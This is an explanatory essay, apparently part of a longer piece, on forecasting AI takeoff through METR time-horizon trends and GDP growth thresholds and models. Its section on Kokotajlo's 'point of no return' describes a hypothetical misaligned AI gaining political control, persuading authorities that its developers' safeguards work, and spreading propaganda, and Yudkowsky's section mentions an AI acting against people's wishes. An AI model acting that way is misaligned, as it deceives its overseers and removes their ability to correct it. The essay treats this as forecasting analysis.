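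On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

The results favour a break in 2024 over a single steady trend, but they don't establish that progress keeps accelerating. Two straight lines imply that growth changed speed once and then stayed steady, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep accelerating. Several of these curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

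The break may also be limited to work that computers can check, since the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Kwa and colleagues had thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to raise the growth rate, but they had also warned that it might bring a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

Others have argued for faster-than-exponential growth on more theoretical grounds. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This follows from how the horizon is defined and doesn't require a sudden improvement in the AI. Orban (2025) also proposes faster-than-exponential growth in *Jolting Technologies*, but tests his method for detecting it only on simulated data.

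### Has the curve already started to flatten?

By contrast, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) conclude that a plateau in the near future is about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where yearly gains stop growing and start to shrink, was on 6 June 2025. Their preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, came out in February, and the paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper with a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

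Ge and colleagues explain the recent rise as one technology taking over from another. Ordinary language models improved quickly, but their progress slowed as larger training runs became too expensive. Reasoning arrived in time to keep total capability growing. Ge and colleagues multiply the two contributions instead of adding them, because reasoning is useless without a good underlying model and makes a good one much better.

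Their theorem covers any number of technologies, k, each following its own sigmoid:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the logistic function, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between one inflection and the next. They prove that the total goes through three phases:

- Before time 0, all k technologies are growing, and f rises roughly like e^(kx).
- Between time 0 and kα, the technologies flatten one after another, and f follows roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
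- After kα, f stays between 1/4 and its maximum of 1.

For example, suppose three technologies each raise total capability by 10% a year while they are far below their ceilings. The total grows by 33% a year at first, since 1.1³ is about 1.33. Growth falls to 21% when one technology flattens and to 10% when a second does, then stops when the third does. Someone who starts measuring late could mistake this slowing growth for a steady exponential.

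The theorem shows how exponential-looking growth can end, but not when it will end for AI. It assumes a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, so growth must eventually plateau. It also implies that the percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. To match the AI data, Ge and colleagues fit a version that adds reasoning when the first reasoning models appear. They accept that the forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough on that scale.

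### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and measured horizons. The error is 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 minutes and 18 minutes.

This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, then scored both curves in minutes. METR instead fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors on every model. Scoring in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 4 minutes instead of 2 seconds is wrong by a factor of 120 but adds only about 16 to the total squared error, while one that misses the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300.

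The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They acknowledge all of this, call the comparison unfair, and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

Early data can't rule out a sigmoid. When a sigmoid has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it initially followed. At its inflection, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. Even that gap is hard to see in a single model. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% range of 117 to 480. METR also argues against fitting sigmoids at all, because with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

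### What newer models did to the forecast

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a rough ceiling. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. If the curve was between those values at the June inflection, its ceiling was about 3 to 4.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours, on the same suite. METR added it in December 2025, but it wasn't one of the 15 models in the fit. The estimate ranged from under 2 hours to 21 hours, so it was weak evidence on its own. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours 11 days after the date on the preprint, and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May.

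Part of that jump could come from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5 to 7 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone doesn't rule out such a ceiling. Adding Mythos makes a plateau at that height look very unlikely, but a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling would still fit.

The model that multiplies two sigmoids is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, two months after METR's chart ends. Its inflection points are November 2024 for ordinary model ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

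However, both forecasts were already too low by then. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it would have been just under 4 hours in February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. So far, the long-run exponential has predicted too little growth, whereas it would predict too much if progress plateaued.

### How long it would take to tell the curves apart

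Suppose four curves start today from the same horizon and with the same percentage growth rate. One continues exponentially, one becomes linear, one is hyperbolic, and one is a sigmoid at its inflection point. The table shows when each alternative would differ from the exponential by a factor of two, which is about the size of METR's uncertainty for a single model.

| Alternative to the exponential | Doublings needed | Time if doubling takes 131 days | Time if doubling takes 207 days |
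|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1.1 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Sigmoid at its inflection | 1.9 | 8 months | 13 months |
| Linear | 2.4 | 10 months | 16 months |

Measuring several models released over the period would give a clearer answer than measuring one, particularly because METR's errors are largely shared across models. If its tasks are too easy, METR will overestimate every model's horizon, but the slope of the trend will change much less. A new task suite can change the slope too, so the comparison works only if METR tests old and new models on the same tasks.

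The lack of long enough tasks is a bigger obstacle than time. Starting from 16 hours, the exponential would reach about 34 hours before it could be distinguished from the hyperbolic curve, 60 hours before it could be distinguished from the sigmoid, and 86 hours before it could be distinguished from the straight line. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. METR usually has around four people attempt each task, so timing an 86-hour task properly would mean paying four experts for about two working weeks each.

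## What rate of GDP growth would signal a slow takeoff?

METR's tasks may soon be too short for researchers to distinguish one growth curve from another. GDP has no such limit, because statisticians can add up an economy's output however large it becomes. But GDP reflects how people use AI rather than its capabilities, so researchers disagree about whether it would reveal a takeoff in time.

### From 9% to 100% a year

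No one has established a single growth rate as the sign of a slow takeoff. The range of 10–30% a year roughly covers thresholds that several people proposed for different purposes.

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years, growing 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling, at 9% a year, should similarly come before a two-year doubling.

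Ajeya Cotra sets her threshold by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she says that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the revolution and 1% after it. She calls AI "transformative" if it could cause another tenfold acceleration, which would raise world economic growth from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

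*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, a threshold at the top of Cotra's range.

The lowest single-year figure is 10% growth in world output. Christiano suggested it as a possible bet when he and Yudkowsky were looking for an observation they would predict differently. He thought world output would very likely grow that much in a single year before any AI catastrophe.

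| Threshold | Proposed by | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year doubling | Christiano | 9% | 8 years |
| One year of 10% growth | Christiano | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Four-year doubling | Christiano | 19% | 4 years |
| Transformative AI | Cotra | 20–30% | 3.8–2.6 years |
| Explosive growth | Davidson | Over 30% | Under 2.6 years |
| Two-year doubling | Christiano | 41% | 2 years |
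| One-year doubling | Christiano | 100% | 1 year |

Unlike the other thresholds, Cotra's is based on potential rather than actual growth. AI counts as transformative if it would raise growth to 20–30% once people used it everywhere it was profitable. If laws or slow-moving firms kept it out of most workplaces, transformative AI could exist while world output still grew by 3%.

Over fifteen years, the low end of the range, 10% annual growth, multiplies output by 4.2, and the high end, 30%, multiplies it by 51. At 3% growth, those increases would take 48 and 133 years.

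### Why the order of the doublings matters

One year's growth rate can't show whether a takeoff is slow. Both economies in this example grow by 30% in the fourth year and 100% in the fifth:

| Year | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Growth over the first four years | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |

Economy A has a slow takeoff because its output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Economy B has a fast takeoff, though it also passes through a year of 30% growth. People in A have several years of obvious upheaval in which to respond, compared with little more than one year in B.

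If A grew by 3% a year before the table begins, it fails the eight-year version of the test. Counting in whole years, its first two-year doubling covers years four and five, and its output grew only 1.9-fold in the eight years before that. To pass this version too, A would have needed its growth to start rising earlier.

The four-to-one ratio limits how sharply growth can accelerate. An economy whose successive doublings take 16 years, 4 years and 1 year only just passes. An economy on a hyperbolic path passes if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the last. The simplest hyperbolic path, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, can therefore count as a slow takeoff.

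The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a similar limit for AI's own output. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching people's output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI went from producing almost nothing to matching people, which together with some ordinary growth doubles total output, so the takeoff is slow.

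If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces half as much as people. By then, total output has grown by about half over the previous four years, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is AI output roughly tripling every year.

A slow takeoff also takes time. If world output starts doubling annually four years from now, the takeoff counts as slow only if growth averages at least 19% until then. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks it will double output within a year, will therefore usually predict a fast takeoff by this test, even if they expect AI to improve smoothly.

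### War, recovery and catch-up

Large economies have occasionally grown within the 10–30% range. According to the official national accounts, US real GDP grew by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943. Growth was 8–9% in 1940 and 1944, so GDP did not double even over the best four years.

China has come closest to sustaining such growth. According to Davidson, its GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. At that rate, output doubles every 7.6 years and grows about 38-fold in 40 years.

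Wartime growth and catch-up growth both have limits, so neither resembles a takeoff. A government mobilising for war can employ people without jobs, lengthen working hours and run factories through the night, but it can't add workers and hours indefinitely. A poorer country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use, but this gets harder as it catches up.

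Growth from recovering after a slump is also limited. If output falls from 100 to 90 and then returns to 100, it grows by 11% in the second year, but the economy produces no more than it did before the slump. When Christiano proposed the 10% bet, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of 10% growth that merely followed a pandemic year of no growth. Over those two years, output would have grown by only 4.9% a year.

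Countries with the most advanced technology can't grow by copying others, and their growth has been much slower and steadier. American GDP per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with the Great Depression as the main exception. In a slow takeoff, AI would have to speed up growth in these countries and raise output well above its previous peak.

Growth of 10% in world output would stand out even in a good year. Christiano recalled that world output grew by 5.5% in 2006–07 and by 3–4% a year from 2010 to the time of the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if it clearly came from the widespread use of AI.

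### Has output ever accelerated this fast?

AI Impacts searched for historical precedents for a fast takeoff. Because ancient economies took centuries to double, the researchers applied Christiano's four-to-one ratio to intervals of any length. They searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for times when output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or less.

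They found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, in around 9000 BC.

The second case is less certain because the records are sparse. AI Impacts estimated that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC.

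A third possible case did not qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

Christiano had meant to set a threshold that no historical acceleration had crossed, but after seeing the search, he accepted that he was wrong. He suspects that better data would make the two early accelerations look more gradual. The estimates for those periods come mainly from guesses about population, combined with the assumption that output per person hardly changed. On the same data, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, so a fast takeoff would be the first in five thousand years.

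A separate objection is that 30% growth is far higher than any the world has seen. Davidson replies that this reasoning would have been wrong repeatedly in the past. In the data he uses, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

This shows that growth can leave its previous range, but it is little help in predicting when. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the interval had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30% in about 1940. Davidson acknowledges that curves fitted to the long-run data typically imply that growth should already be about 7% a year, and that some of the ancient figures may be badly wrong.

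### Could people lose control before growth rises?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who worked on AI Impacts' search, argues that GDP is a poor guide to both the timing and the speed of a takeoff. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks it could easily come before growth in world output speeds up.

His argument is that faster growth and a loss of control are separate effects of AI progress. Each requires certain abilities, and each takes some time to follow once AI has them:

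date of faster growth = date AI gains the economically useful abilities + time to deploy them

point of no return = date AI gains the dangerous abilities + time for them to take effect

The two dates would coincide only if the abilities arrived together and the delays matched. Suppose AI gains both sets of abilities in the same year. If firms need four years to deploy it widely but an AI needs only one to gain political control, the point of no return comes three years before growth accelerates.

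Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect this order. Succeeding in politics or war may be easier than speeding up a whole economy, which requires new products, factories and robots. Cost may also matter less in politics or war. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would have to replace about 6,000 people earning $60,000 a year to pay for itself, but a political faction could afford one as an adviser.

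The AI might not need to take power openly. If its developers had failed to make it safe, it could gain time by persuading the authorities that the developers' safeguards worked and that critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be making that case. Less capable AI could also cause lasting damage by making propaganda so effective that societies could no longer reason about the problem. Growth might also stay low if rival powers kept their best AI secret instead of selling it.

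He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled much of the world's ocean trade. Yet world output was still close to its ancient trend and did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. For many of the people Europeans conquered, the decisive events came well before that acceleration.

Kokotajlo also describes a case in which Christiano's test would give a misleading answer. AI advances gradually, many companies have profitable systems, and the public is alarmed, but each system takes years to deploy across the economy. By the time the early ones raise output, far better ones exist, and GDP growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had years of warning.

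In the other case, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and suddenly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents. But the AGI is so expensive, and so dependent on getting more computers and overcoming restrictions on its use, that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Under the test, this counts as a slow takeoff, although the crucial change was sudden.

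Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how many different systems and developers there are, how worried people are, and how much the world has already changed. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety, but he accepts that there is no precise test for them. He also calls his arguments inconclusive and concedes that growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

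Christiano remained unconvinced, because he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. That would let firms deploy a system and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives. He also disputes the colonial precedent, because the conquering countries were already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.13% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700.

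He said the modern equivalent of that history might be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, which means growth of 4.7% and then 10.4% a year. Kokotajlo thought economists might still attribute the growth to catch-up and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling. He accepted that the history supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than output worldwide. But if experts can reasonably dismiss the sign for that long, governments have little time to act on it.

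### Could growth stay ordinary until the end?

Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until a sudden catastrophe because he thinks laws and bureaucracy hold back the economy more than a shortage of good ideas does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes afterwards, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He makes similar claims about housing, aircraft and medical technology. He says the company whose AI ends the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving it.

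An AI acting against people's wishes would not wait for approval, so the break would come once an AI could act outside the economy altogether. Yudkowsky compares the change to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny improvement in the design makes an enormous difference to the result. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 more, but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001.

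Christiano replies that AI could help to make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and it seems unlikely to him that every government would prevent this. He also expects any world-changing system to have useful predecessors. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and it would have taken off first. If an AI that can end the world could appear without useful predecessors, AI products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without them too.

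Regulation would still make his threshold hard to reach. If it held half of the economy to 3% growth a year, the other half would have to grow by 30% a year for total output to double in four years. If it held three quarters to that rate, the remaining quarter would have to grow by 47% a year.

Yudkowsky responds to the point about predecessors by arguing that inventions often come from the edge of a field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to the huge sums that others were spending on transport, and a small team with unusual computing resources built AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Chimpanzees also have much the same kind of brain as humans but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can.

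Much of this disagreement is about how crowded AI research will be. Christiano assumes that by then an industry will have spent trillions of dollars looking for improvements, leaving few large ones for a newcomer to find. He says he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people hold back from using AI to speed up AI research and then change their minds. He has put the overall chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%.

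The proposed bet on 10% growth shows the limits of GDP as evidence. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win it until the world ended. Growth of 10% caused by AI would favour Christiano, though Yudkowsky says his view doesn't rule it out. Ordinary growth would favour Yudkowsky only weakly, because Christiano also expects it for a while.

### What GDP leaves out

Christiano treats economic output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones, not as a direct measure of capability. GDP may be an unreliable indicator because it counts goods and services at the prices people pay. If someone drafts a contract with a free AI instead of paying a lawyer $500, she still has her contract, but GDP no longer includes the $500 payment.

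Statisticians also struggle to measure improvements in quality. If a $20 subscription gives answers twice as useful as last year's, measured real output rises only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price. They generally value a company's in-house research at its cost, so an AI that made a laboratory's researchers ten times as productive on the same budget would not affect GDP until the results reached customers.

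Even perfectly measured GDP can fail to reflect most of an improvement in technology. Suppose AI makes half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper and the other half 10% cheaper. The basket now costs $50, so the same money buys twice as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about $45, and the same money buys 2.2 times as much. GDP is then a reasonable measure of what people can afford, since they still have to pay for the other half, but it barely reflects the further thousandfold improvement in technology.

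Delays make GDP less useful as a warning. New technology can even reduce output at first, while firms retrain staff and reorganise their work. Davidson cites research from 2017 suggesting that a technology's economic effects may lag its cutting edge by decades. Nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is over, and GDP figures come out weeks or months after the period they cover and are revised for years. These reporting delays matter little at 3% annual growth, but an economy that doubles in a year grows by about 6% a month.

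GDP growth could also rise without a takeoff, because a new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not its AI turns out to be useful. But an extra $500 billion of construction would add only 0.5% to a world economy of $100 trillion.

### Signs that could come earlier

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what might happen before output accelerated. Christiano guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to be more like trillions before a takeoff, funded largely by investors hoping for future profits. He also expected chip production to expand hugely and the prices of its inputs to rise steeply. Steel production might not rise, because new industrial capacity would go into computers.

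Yudkowsky objected that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value with little effect on housing or steel. Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better guide than world GDP, though still not a great one. Share prices can move early because they reflect investors' expectations, but those expectations can be too high.

Davidson looks for signs in the parts of the economy that AI would change first. Manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected GDP. He would expect the first signs to appear in the economic value of machine learning, then in data on information technology, then in economy-wide measures such as productivity, and finally in GDP. The earliest signs are the easiest to misread, because many small industries grow quickly for a while without affecting total growth.

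In a 2021 paper that Davidson discusses, the economist William Nordhaus tried to specify what American data should show if information technology were about to cause explosive growth. For example, productivity and wages should rise faster, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital as capital, such as machines and software, replaces workers.

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests showed no sign that explosive growth was approaching. The other two showed the economy moving toward it, but so slowly that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, though not against it later in the century. But the data ended in 2014, before the first GPT model, and covered information technology as a whole, so machine learning could have been growing rapidly while still being too small a part of the sector to notice.

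## How would growing capability turn into GDP growth of 10–30% a year?

A technology's effect on GDP growth depends on how fast its output grows and on its share of spending. The economist Philip Trammell explains that real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If AI accounts for 5% of spending and its output triples in a year (200% growth), it adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth. If it accounts for 0.5%, the same tripling adds one point.

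As AI improves, its share of spending rises if AI can do everything people do, but can fall if people are still needed for part of the work.

### If AI can do everything people do

Christiano has used the simplest model of this case, in which total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
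|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Growth is between 10% and 30% for just one year. Before that, AI is too small a part of the economy to matter much, and soon afterwards it is most of the economy. The range lasts longer if AI output grows more slowly:

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI's share of output when total growth reaches 10% | AI's share when total growth reaches 30% | Time between the two |
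|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 5% | 15% | 1.1 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 10% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 4.4 years |
| 30% | 33% | Approaches 100% | No end |

In the last row, total growth rises slowly at first, then approaches 30% and stays there. If AI starts at 1% of human output, total growth takes 15 years to reach 10%.

If AI output grows linearly instead, GDP growth starts high and then falls. If AI starts from nothing and adds 10% of today's total output every year, GDP grows by 10% in the first year, 9.1% in the second and 5.3% in the tenth. If it adds three times as much, growth starts at 30% and stays above 10% for seven years, but AI must then add 30% of today's output every year.

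In this model, an economy can grow by 10–30% a year for decades only if AI output grows at roughly the same rate. If AI output doubles or triples every year, economic growth stays in that range only briefly before becoming much faster.

### If people remain a bottleneck

Now suppose that production needs both AI and people, and neither can do the other's part. One formula for this is:

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/H)

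Y is total output, A is AI output and H is human output. If H stays at 1 while A starts at 1 and triples every year, Y rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.8, 1.93 and 1.98. Its yearly growth is 50%, 20%, 7% and 2%, the first table's figures in reverse order. Total output never more than doubles, however good AI becomes.

AI's share of income falls from 50% to 1% over those four years because its services become so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on work that only people can do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It helps explain why televisions have become cheap while childcare, which takes about as many workers per child as before, has become expensive.

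Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that this effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly all the work, and can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. Computing, for example, has improved rapidly without speeding up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that computers became far cheaper over several decades while the American economy kept growing at its usual rate.

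A bottleneck doesn't necessarily keep growth low, however, because its effect depends on how much work remains for people and how badly everything else needs that work. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the most that automation could raise output:

largest possible increase = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can't do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. When σ is 0, the economy must use all tasks in fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, scarce tasks matter less and the possible increase gets larger.

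The formula assumes that AI does its tasks in unlimited quantities and that people move to the tasks that remain. With f at 50% and σ at 0.5, the increase is fourfold. It was only twofold in the previous example because nobody moved to other tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can't do | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 4 times | 11 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times | 128 times |
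| 10% | 32 times | 100 times | 3,200 times |
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times | 36,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital substitutes for labour in the United States, so they regard the first column as pessimistic. Even in that column, where people still do a quarter of all tasks, output rises eightfold. That takes 22 years at 10% annual growth and eight years at 30%.

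The larger numbers are less realistic because AI can't do an unlimited amount of any task. If it did only ten times as much of every task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of people already working.

### Why building workers is different from building machines

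Ordinary investment has diminishing returns. If a firm doubles its machines without adding workers, each worker has twice as many machines to operate, and output rises by only 26% in a standard model in which capital earns a third of income. A country therefore can't grow quickly for long just by buying more machines.

An AI that does everything a worker can do would remove this limit, because a firm could build workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, and the next doubling would work just as well as the last. Growth would then depend on how much people invest and what the investment produces:

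growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

If people invest 40% of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out each year (depreciation), then the economy grows by 10% a year without any new inventions.

New ideas would add to this. Davidson argues that for most of history, growth sped up through a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, the number of researchers has kept growing, but ideas have become harder to find. These effects have roughly cancelled out, so output per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI could replace people in research as well as production, more output would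 pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and the loop would start again.

The same theory implies that growth will slow this century if AI doesn't replace researchers, because populations are growing more slowly. Davidson therefore finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

The loop accelerates growth if doubling the machines, AI workers and research more than doubles output. By Bloom's estimate of how hard ideas are to find, doubling research raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling all the machines and AI workers, at a fixed level of technology, would then have to raise output by more than about 60%, since 1.6 × 1.25 is 2. In theory it should raise output by 100%, because a second copy of every factory and worker should produce as much as the first. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that accelerating growth is hard to avoid in these models once AI can replace labour.

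Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are very sensitive to the returns to capital they assume. If returns diminish slightly, growth eventually fades, and if they increase slightly, output becomes infinite. It also argues that increasing returns in one firm may not extend to the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows will eventually run out of people who want pizza, and some of its ideas for making pizza won't help anyone make hamburgers.

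The knife edge matters less for growth of 10–30% a year over a decade or two than for growth that never ends. If doubling all capital raised output by 87% instead of 100%, each dollar of capital would still produce about 79% as much after capital had grown tenfold. Growth would slow, but not immediately. The argument about pizza is more serious because it concerns whether people would keep buying.

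### Korinek and Suh's 18%

Several economists have put numbers into models of this kind. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves exponentially, machines can do more and more complex tasks. They can eventually do every task only if there is a limit to how complex human work can be.

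In the "business as usual" scenario it has no maximum, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, as it has in rich countries for a century. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years, and growth settles at 18%. The figure comes from a short formula:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

A is now the yearly output from one unit of capital, ρ is how impatient people are to consume, δ is depreciation, and η is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Growth would be 10% a year if A were 0.34 and 30% if A were 0.74.

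The formula doesn't include the date of full automation, so a faster scenario, in which full automation takes five years, brings high growth sooner but leads to the same long-run rate.

Growth can also reach the 10–30% range before machines can do everything. With Korinek and Suh's σ of 0.5, the economy's annual growth rate is about twice the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year, so automating 5% gives about 10% growth and automating 9% gives about 18%. Beyond that, automating faster doesn't raise growth further, because the economy can't build machines quickly enough to do the newly automatable tasks.

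Fast growth also requires a lot of saving. Korinek and Suh's formula for the savings rate implies that the fully automated economy invests 56% of its output. If people invested only 25%, growth would be 2.5%, even though machines could do every job. The model assumes that people will choose to save more because returns on investment are high.

During the transition, the gain from automation also depends on how much capital the economy already has. In one example where the capital stock can't grow, full automation only doubles output if the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, but raises it elevenfold if it starts with ten times as much capital as labour.

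Korinek and Suh's model has no technological progress apart from automation. When they let AI automate innovation, output can accelerate towards infinity. When they add a fixed supply of an essential input such as minerals, growth eventually stops. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that AI's possible effects also vary widely across standard growth models, from reduced growth to infinite output in finite time.

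### How much does an AI worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu reach higher growth than Korinek and Suh with a much lower savings rate. They also leave out technological progress, but they start from the cost of an AI worker. At 2023 prices, hardware that runs as many operations as a human brain, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ a second, would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, an economy that invests 20% of its output, as Western countries often have, grows by more than 30% a year if its capital wears out slowly.

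The two results differ mainly because of how much a dollar of capital produces each year. For Korinek and Suh it produces 50 cents, but growing 30% a year with a 20% savings rate requires $1.50. Cheap AI workers could raise the figure to $1.50, but Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate leaves out robots. They say an industrial robot for jobs such as welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, each worker would cost $115,000 in total, and the economy would have to invest 83% of its output to grow 30% a year.

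The estimate is just as sensitive to how much computation it takes to match the brain. If it takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the hardware costs $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But if hardware keeps getting cheaper at the rate it has been, that cost would fall more than tenfold within a decade.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines steps that are separate in other models. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

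Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do about 50–70% of tasks. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back much more.

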